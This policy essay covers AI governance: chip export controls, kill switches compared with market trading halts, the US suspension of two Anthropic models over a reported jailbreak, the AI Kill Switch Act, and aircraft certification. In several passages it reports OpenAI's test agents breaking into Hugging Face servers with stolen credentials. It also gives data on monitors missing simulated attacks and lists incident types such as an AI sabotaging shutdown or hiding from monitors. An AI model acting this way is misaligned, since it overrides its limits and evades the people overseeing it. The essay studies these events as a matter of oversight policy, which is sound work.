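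By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that 150,000 of the chips were for Tencent, which the Pentagon had put on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Nvidia told them the approvals carried strict conditions. Even so, the government had approved more chips in a few months than smugglers probably moved in a year.

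China's government then held up most of the deliveries. They were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August Beijing allowed some imports case by case, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Financial Express.

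Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October. It announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Better accounting could reduce smuggling, but governments would still have to decide who should have the chips. Over several decades, the countries that export nuclear equipment developed shared rules on who may receive it, whereas the United States has reversed its policy on the H200 chip within four years.

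### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia equipment and rents out computing power. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* puts its purchases at about $4.6 billion, citing Bloomberg's review of trade records. The article also reports that Megaspeed rented much of the equipment to the Chinese company Alibaba.

Some of the case is on the official record. The Commerce and Justice departments stated in November 2026 that they had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so sellers need a licence to supply them, which the department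 will normally refuse.

Megaspeed denies the allegation that it diverted restricted chips to China, and as of late November 2026 the Justice Department had not charged it. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the official reason for the listing, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. An agency can reach that conclusion without proving that any chip was diverted. One of the seven listed companies belongs to Alibaba, which also denies any diversion. US officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, but no court has found this, and China calls the accusation "groundless", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

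The undisputed facts alone show how slow the system is. After Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the government took 17 months to restrict sales to the company by every other seller. About two years after the investigation began, the public still did not know whether any chips had reached China illegally. The IAEA, by contrast, aims to detect the diversion of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month.

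Experts also disagree about how far the listing reaches. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that the listing omits the usual note extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. The Commerce Department's export bureau replies that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip without a licence is now illegal, wherever the chip was made.

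### Chips rented from another country

Unlike plutonium, AI chips can be used by a country that doesn't possess them. An engineer in Hangzhou, for example, can use chips in Malaysia over the internet. If Alibaba only rented computing power from Megaspeed's data centres, no chip had to cross a border, and a location check would have found every chip in place. Lau and colleagues call this kind of renting a loophole in the US rules.

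The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence to supply a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of remote "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 or H200 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips.

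Under the same assumptions as before, 760 chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is about 2% of the operations needed to reproduce a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, the same chips could reproduce that capability in 90 days after about two years, but if it improves 3-fold a year, they still could not do so after three years.

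The rule also counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips across several sites. Sellers must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. This is a sensible place to put the burden of proof, because the data centre can see who its customers are, which an inspector can't learn by counting chips. Many sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now also require a licence. The same rule rescinded an earlier framework that would also have controlled exports of some model weights.

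Congress may add location checks. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting when advanced chips sent abroad are diverted. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the act was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since announced that it will require many foreign companies that rent out its chips to run software that can report the chips' location for US government audits.

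The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March allowed "periodic" audits as one of several acceptable methods. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that this word doesn't guarantee surprise visits, so an owner could prepare for an inspection. The worry is reasonable. The IAEA's right to visit at short notice is meant to address the same problem, and chips are much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

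### Physics, politics and the nuclear comparison

Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where nuclear policies would not work for AI. Scholars use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of the research, but it gives little reason to expect a particular control to work. Hendrycks and colleagues make the bolder claim that governments can adapt non-proliferation directly.

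Afina and Lewis, writing for the think tank Chatham House, object that bomb materials leave traces that inspectors can measure, whereas AI is essentially software. They are right about this difference. A training run leaves no residue for inspectors to sample, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can count the copies. The objection has less force against a system that counts chips instead of tracking software. Baker, in a 2023 study that Hatz reviews, argues that focusing on chips could make checking an AI agreement about as manageable as checking past nuclear ones, provided that governments develop the methods in advance.

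In *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Klyman and Piliero accept that chips are a finite input that governments can control. Their main objection is that AI has no clear line between civilian and military use. Most power reactors use uranium with about 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons use about 90%, and an instrument can measure the difference. A model that helps chemists design medicines, however, may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Fujimoto and Benz add that researchers have no way to examine a model and produce evidence of its dangers that all experts could accept.

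Better science might eventually provide one. The nuclear line is also less clear than Klyman and Piliero suggest. The same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material, so inspectors have to watch how a country uses them.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input that a few countries can keep from everyone else. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, but according to the article, Chinese companies will eventually catch up. This concentration is due more to economics than to physics. Many countries have uranium, but most of them lack the equipment to enrich it, which Pakistan and North Korea both acquired. Export controls slowed the spread of that equipment, and they could slow the spread of chipmaking too.

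AI Frontiers also points out that a single bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes useful gradually. A small error in counting chips therefore matters less, but a country can also gain a lot from AI without the most advanced chips.

Two of the physical differences between chips and nuclear material seem to weaken chip control the most. The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, and chips can be used remotely. Governments can regulate remote use through the companies that own the data centres, but they can't stop programmers from finding more efficient methods. An inventory of chips can therefore delay the spread of a capability but probably can't prevent it. AI Frontiers likewise describes export controls as a way to gain time, and raises the question of how a government will use it.

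Other objections are political. Klyman and Piliero note that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, but governments already license and inspect privately owned reactors and could do the same with data centres. Afina and Lewis observe that nuclear control grew out of a well-founded fear of nuclear war, and wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a comparable danger from AI. Without a shared fear, governments are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections, but that could change after an accident or as the evidence accumulates.

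Boudreaux and colleagues warn, based on the Baruch Plan, that a rival is unlikely to think a system of controls fair if it preserves one country's lead. The warning also applies to the present export controls. China has restricted imports of the H200 while encouraging its companies to use domestic chips, and the more of these chips it makes, the less influence the United States will have over its supply. Controls that only deny China chips may therefore make its supply harder to control later.

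An agreement between the United States and China could cover much more. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the two countries controlled over two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models, so their governments could begin to count most of the relevant chips. Each would have to let the other, or an agency both trusted, inspect its most valuable data centres.

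## Legal orders to switch off trading systems and AI models

A government that knows where an AI model is running still needs legal power to stop it and someone who can carry out the order in time. Stock markets have had both for years because a faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before people can meet to discuss it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares in 2012. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors, and Knight had written code to take part. The code was meant to run on eight servers, which broke up customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. A technician left it off one server, and nobody checked the installation. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once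 activated that function.

When the market opened, the eighth server began trading with the old function. The function should have stopped once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted, but a change in 2005 had separated it from the counter that tracked those shares. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customers' orders into more than four million trades. Knight was left owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Knight lost over $460 million, and investors rescued it with $400 million within days. It merged with a competitor the following year.

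The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found several reasons why nobody stopped the program sooner. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but nobody treated them as alarms. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm had no written plan for such an emergency, so its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those servers too.

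An SEC rule already required the check that Knight lacked. Since 2011, brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to run automatic checks that block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that looks like a mistake. The broker has to control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million, the first penalty under the rule. Since 2018 the European Union has also required firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

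A spending limit can work before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Knight's engineers spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause, but the firm was accumulating unwanted positions at an average rate that would have reached a $2 million limit in about one second.

Knight also bore the loss from its own mistake, which was nearly 40 times the fine. That gives other brokers a strong reason to install the checks even if nobody inspects them. AI developers have less reason to do so, because the damage may fall on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

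### Halts for a whole market

Exchanges can also halt all trading at once. The United States introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

A pause in trading is meant to give people time to check what is happening and buyers time to arrive. Some of the best evidence that this works comes from a five-second pause on 6 May 2010. A widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in it. According to the official investigation, the price steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. Many individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling, and a few briefly traded for a penny.

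Critics think an announced threshold can also make a fall worse, because people who expect a halt hurry to sell before it comes. This seemed to happen in China in January 2016. A new system paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and when trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes. Regulators scrapped the system that evening, after four days of trading.

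The American halts did better in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic drove the index down 7% on four days, triggering a halt each time. On three of those days the index closed below its level at the halt, but its fall never reached the second threshold of 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Its members had helped to design the system, and the Federal Reserve was supporting markets during the same weeks, so the halts may have been only part of the reason. China's two thresholds were also much closer together, so a small further fall after the first pause was enough to trigger the second. The evidence favours short halts with widely spaced thresholds, but does not establish that stopping a market always calms it.

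### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used a legal order to take an AI model offline, apparently for the first time. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public, while a limited group of customers got Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

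At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from both models unless the Commerce Department granted a licence. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

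Two weeks later Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and also let their foreign employees and Anthropic's use it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, in which he credits unspecified "appropriate safeguards". *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The public had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

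### How using a model in California can count as an export

Export law is an odd tool for this, since the model never left the country. The argument that it applies rests on a rule about sharing information. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer from India who is in the US on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

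The Commerce Department can also write to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence for something it previously did freely. Such a letter takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the department has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but that none was nearly as broad as the Anthropic directive.

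The main legal question is whether letting somebody use a model counts as releasing its technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because a user receives answers but never sees the weights or the source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

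The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. But people can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes that version. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that individual answers count as controlled technology if they help somebody build cyberattack tools. The letter, though, named the models rather than any particular kind of answer.

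The legal case is therefore strongest for employees who handle the weights and weakest for ordinary users, who were nearly all of the people affected. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. A company sued over the order on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

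### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

The government acted because another company reported that it had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning it had got around the safeguards. According to Gold, that company was Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from a false alarm.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Rozenshtein describes Sacks' account, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

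Acting before the facts are settled can be reasonable. The case for a sweeping suspension, as Loveless sets it out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that officials can stop the transfer first and argue about its technical merits afterwards. If they had spent weeks arguing first and a hostile government had used that time to break into power stations, apologizing for the delay would have done little to repair the damage.

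Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. This had revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that its own teams, the US and British governments and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards, and that no tester had found a way to unlock its hacking abilities broadly. The company doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

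More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Their support makes Anthropic's account of the jailbreak more credible, although many of them relied on such models for their work. The order may also have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this concern with it.

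Much of the dispute depends on what a government should compare a model with. Anthropic argued that the order denied foreigners little because they could get the same help elsewhere. Hoefer contrasts this with a stricter approach, in which a dangerous ability is enough to justify control whether or not other models have it. The stricter approach would let a government act before an ability spreads, when acting still does some good. But nearly every leading model has some ability that officials could call dangerous, so the approach would also let them restrict almost any model they chose. A government that adopted it would at least have to apply it to GPT-5.5 as well.

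Even a justified order has drawbacks. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, former export control official William Reinsch warns that strict American controls encourage foreign customers to buy elsewhere and foreign companies to develop alternatives. He gives satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment as earlier examples. One person quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) said of such models, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off."

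### Why an order works on a hosted model

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic hosted the models and obeyed. Nobody had to find copies or persuade users. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied, as companies with offices, bank accounts and staff in the United States usually do.

However, the order also cut off Americans, though the government wanted to exclude only foreigners, because Anthropic had no dependable way to tell them apart. A developer can shut out one group of users only if it can already identify them when the order arrives. Customers also had to look for the models inside their own software. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check for programs and agents that automatically switched to the newest model, and for outside suppliers that might still be sending requests to it.

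If Anthropic had instead published Fable 5's weights when it released the model on 9 June, no order could have recalled the copies people downloaded before Lutnick's letter arrived three days later. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets over three million downloads a month, or about 100,000 a day. At that rate, people would have downloaded Fable 5 some 300,000 times by the time the letter arrived.

Something similar happened with encryption. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon at the time, but copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The investigation did not stop people abroad from using the program.

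Threatening to ban an open-weight model could speed up its spread, because people would download it while they could, much as an approaching trading halt may speed up selling. The export rules exempt software that has already spread widely, and Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped licensing because nobody can contain them once they are public. A developer that publishes a dangerous model may therefore face less legal control than one that keeps the same model on its own machines. The law should arguably be stricter with the developer that publishes, but any restriction would have to apply before publication.

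### Automatic stops that developers are building

A legal order depends on officials, who need hours or days to act, so developers are also working on ways to stop an agent within minutes. OpenAI already expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no human involved.

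False alarms are one reason to keep a person involved for now. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous. If its monitor catches half of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and five true ones. If every alarm stopped an agent, staff would soon look for ways to switch off the monitor. These figures are invented, but false alarms will outnumber true ones wherever dangerous behaviour is rare, unless the monitor is extremely accurate.

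Monitors also miss a lot. Anthropic has reported that its automated monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour in a test of 40 simulated attacks, each of which the monitor examined ten times. The monitor caught only eight attacks every time and never caught 20 of them, so the 50% seems to include any attack caught at least once in ten tries. A real attack would allow only one try, and the monitor's average success rate on a single try must have been between 23% and 47%. The attacks were specially designed for the test, so the monitor may do better against clumsier behaviour.

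Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator stop one request, one agent or a company's entire account. It then blocks the passwords and keys that the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the company issued itself, but the product would not help with stolen ones, such as those for the 14 Hugging Face accounts that OpenAI's agents found online.

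Chips could also be designed to stop by default. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that work only while they have a valid authorisation. A government could stop a model by letting the authorisation expire, without having to find the model first. This is the only one of these mechanisms that could stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model. It would not affect the millions of chips already sold, and the center says existing versions of the technology need strengthening against people who try to get around it.

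Developers could also borrow the simplest control in finance, a fixed limit. A program could stop any test in which agents contact an outside address, create an administrator account or use more than a set amount of computing power. It would not need to judge whether the agents meant harm, and they would find it hard to persuade it not to stop the test. OpenAI's agents had contacted an outside address by 26 May, long before anyone understood what they were doing. An agent that knew the limits might stay just below them, and normal work would sometimes exceed them, so a developer would still need monitors.

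### The AI Kill Switch Act

The June order relied on a law written for other purposes. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, have proposed one written for AI, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). They introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. If both houses have not passed the bill when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

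The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If renting one H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours. Under the assumptions used earlier for training runs, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which falls between the European and Californian thresholds. A threshold in dollars goes out of date faster than one in operations, because it is affected by falling chip prices as well as by more efficient methods. The bill tries to deal with this by having the government update the definition every year.

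A company is covered only if it makes such a system available to others, for instance over the internet, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered purely for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. Covered companies would have to be able to cut off a single user, end all access, or shut the system down. The agency would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt essential services. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the aim is a response that matches the severity of the incident.

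Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The bill counts four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
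- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, the government may order the company to take measures up to a full shutdown. The company must keep the weights and records, warn its users where practicable and confirm that it has obeyed, and the agency must then verify this. Keeping the weights is sensible because investigators could not otherwise find out what went wrong.

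Disobeying such an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations a fine of up to $2 million. The smallest company covered has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would equal about two weeks of its revenue for each day it disobeyed. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day and could afford to pay, but the government could still ask a court to enforce the order.

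An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a kill switch is too simple a fix for misbehaving agents, and the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that a compulsory switch would cause disaster. Attackers might misuse such a switch, but a developer that hosts its models can already switch them off, so the bill would mostly require companies to maintain and protect that ability.

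### The Hugging Face breach under the bill

Lieu's office posted the version of the bill dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its servers. The timing may explain why the bill fits the incident so badly.

The bill doesn't count any of the four kinds of incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the breach was exempt. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents on another company's servers were no longer in one, but the bill doesn't attach that condition to "other structured testing".

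The other difficulty is that the attack came mainly from an internal model that OpenAI had not released. The bill would cover OpenAI because of its products, but an unreleased model has no outside users and earns no revenue. If the $500 million has to come from a single model, even a model released in 2026 could not qualify until 2027, because it earned nothing in 2025. Congress presumably means a company's total AI revenue, but the bill should make that explicit.

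CISA could fix some of this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems. That requirement doesn't include the definition of an incident, so only Congress could narrow the exemption for tests.

The 15-day reporting deadline would also have been too late. OpenAI's staff linked an alarm to the agents' message board on 27 June, so a report would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. If the 15 days had started on 5 July, when staff found that agents controlled the software library, the report would have been due a week after the attack ended.

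A better rule would apply to any sufficiently powerful model that a company runs, whether or not the company sells it, and would exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. Developers could still try to make their models misbehave in a sealed sandbox without having to report every success.

### The risk of political misuse

A government can use a fast off switch against a company it dislikes. Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect most of the country during the protests of January 2011. Like Anthropic, the providers obeyed because they operated under the laws of the government giving the order. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

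The June order raised this suspicion because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Rozenshtein reports that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that the government did not restrict GPT-5.5 even though the same technique worked on it.

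However, Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic received an order because it had refused a request. The secrecy of the process makes it impossible to tell how much the earlier quarrel mattered, which is a good reason to change the process even if the officials acted honestly.

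Stock exchanges largely avoid the problem because they publish the rules for a halt in advance, and the same rules apply to everyone.

| | Market-wide trading halt | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A published percentage fall in the S&P 500 | Officials' private judgment of a jailbreak | Officials' finding that one of four kinds of incident has occurred |
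| Whom it binds | Everyone who trades US shares | One company | The company whose system was involved |
| When it ends | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day | When the Commerce Department writes again | No set date |

Nobody can yet reduce the danger of an AI model to a single number, so officials will have to use some judgment, but they can explain beforehand how they will use it. Hoefer notes that a centre within the Commerce Department already tests leading models before release, and he wants a published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. Shortly before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but on the basis of an outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to create such a system.

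The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on the June order. The government could act only after an incident, so a jailbreak demonstrated by a tester would probably not be enough. It would have to respond proportionately and report to Congress. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

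These protections are weaker than they look, because the company has to obey while it appeals, and the first appeal goes to the official who gave the order. Obeying first makes sense in an emergency. But the Fable 5 order lasted less than three weeks, and a court may take longer than that to rule. A shutdown at the wrong moment could ruin a smaller company before it won its case.

An expiry date would help more. British ministers can make sweeping emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but the regulations lapse within about a week unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days at most even if they do. If Congress had set a similar condition on the June order, the Commerce Department would have had to make its case about the jailbreak to legislators by about 19 June or let Anthropic switch the models back on.

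## Aircraft certification and outside audits of AI developers

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government act once an AI system has caused an incident. Aviation regulators act much earlier, by barring an airliner from carrying passengers until its manufacturer has shown the regulators that the design is safe. Some governments now require AI developers to have their safety work checked, though these rules are much weaker than those for aircraft.

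### How an aircraft gets its certificate

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a new aircraft design once the manufacturer has shown that it meets the agency's requirements. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly passengers in it.

FAA guidance limits how often a failure may occur according to how much harm it would do.

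| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that a design might have about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each one no more than one accident per billion hours.

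Nobody can test for that directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate a system's failure rate from the measured failure rates of its parts. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. As with two copies of an AI model guarding each other, the calculation is wrong if one cause can disable both pumps. The rules therefore also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

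Aircraft manufacturers test what they can. They load a wing to 150% of the greatest force they expect in service, fire dead birds into running engines, and show that a full cabin can empty within 90 seconds through half its exits.

Supervision continues after approval. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates them. The board is independent of the FAA and often criticises it. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. This confidential reporting system was created after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington and killed all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

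### How much credit regulation deserves

In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39.

Regulation is not the only reason flying became safer. Engines became more reliable, simulators improved training, and airlines had commercial reasons to avoid crashes. But regulators required some of the most useful equipment, including alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground and, after a collision over California killed 82 people in 1986, systems that warn of other aircraft. Airlines might have bought this equipment eventually without being required to, but probably not every airline and not as soon.

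Passengers in some countries still face a far higher risk than passengers in others, even though their airlines fly the same types of aircraft. This suggests that safety depends on supervision of maintenance and training as well as certification of the design. Regulation probably deserves a substantial share of the credit for safer flying, but nobody can say how much, because countries with strong regulators also tend to have better airports and more money.

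### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check work on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. Late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The software relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two, and could activate repeatedly.

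Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. According to a 2020 congressional investigation, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know how powerful MCAS had become when they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused Boeing's MCAS software to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia until the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to such a failure. In December it estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over roughly 45 years. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

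The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash and after China and the European Union had already acted. Until then, it had relied on pilots to cope, even though it knew the cause and had an alarming estimate of its own. OpenAI's staff made a similar judgment in June 2026, when they learned that agents were misusing the software library but let the test continue.

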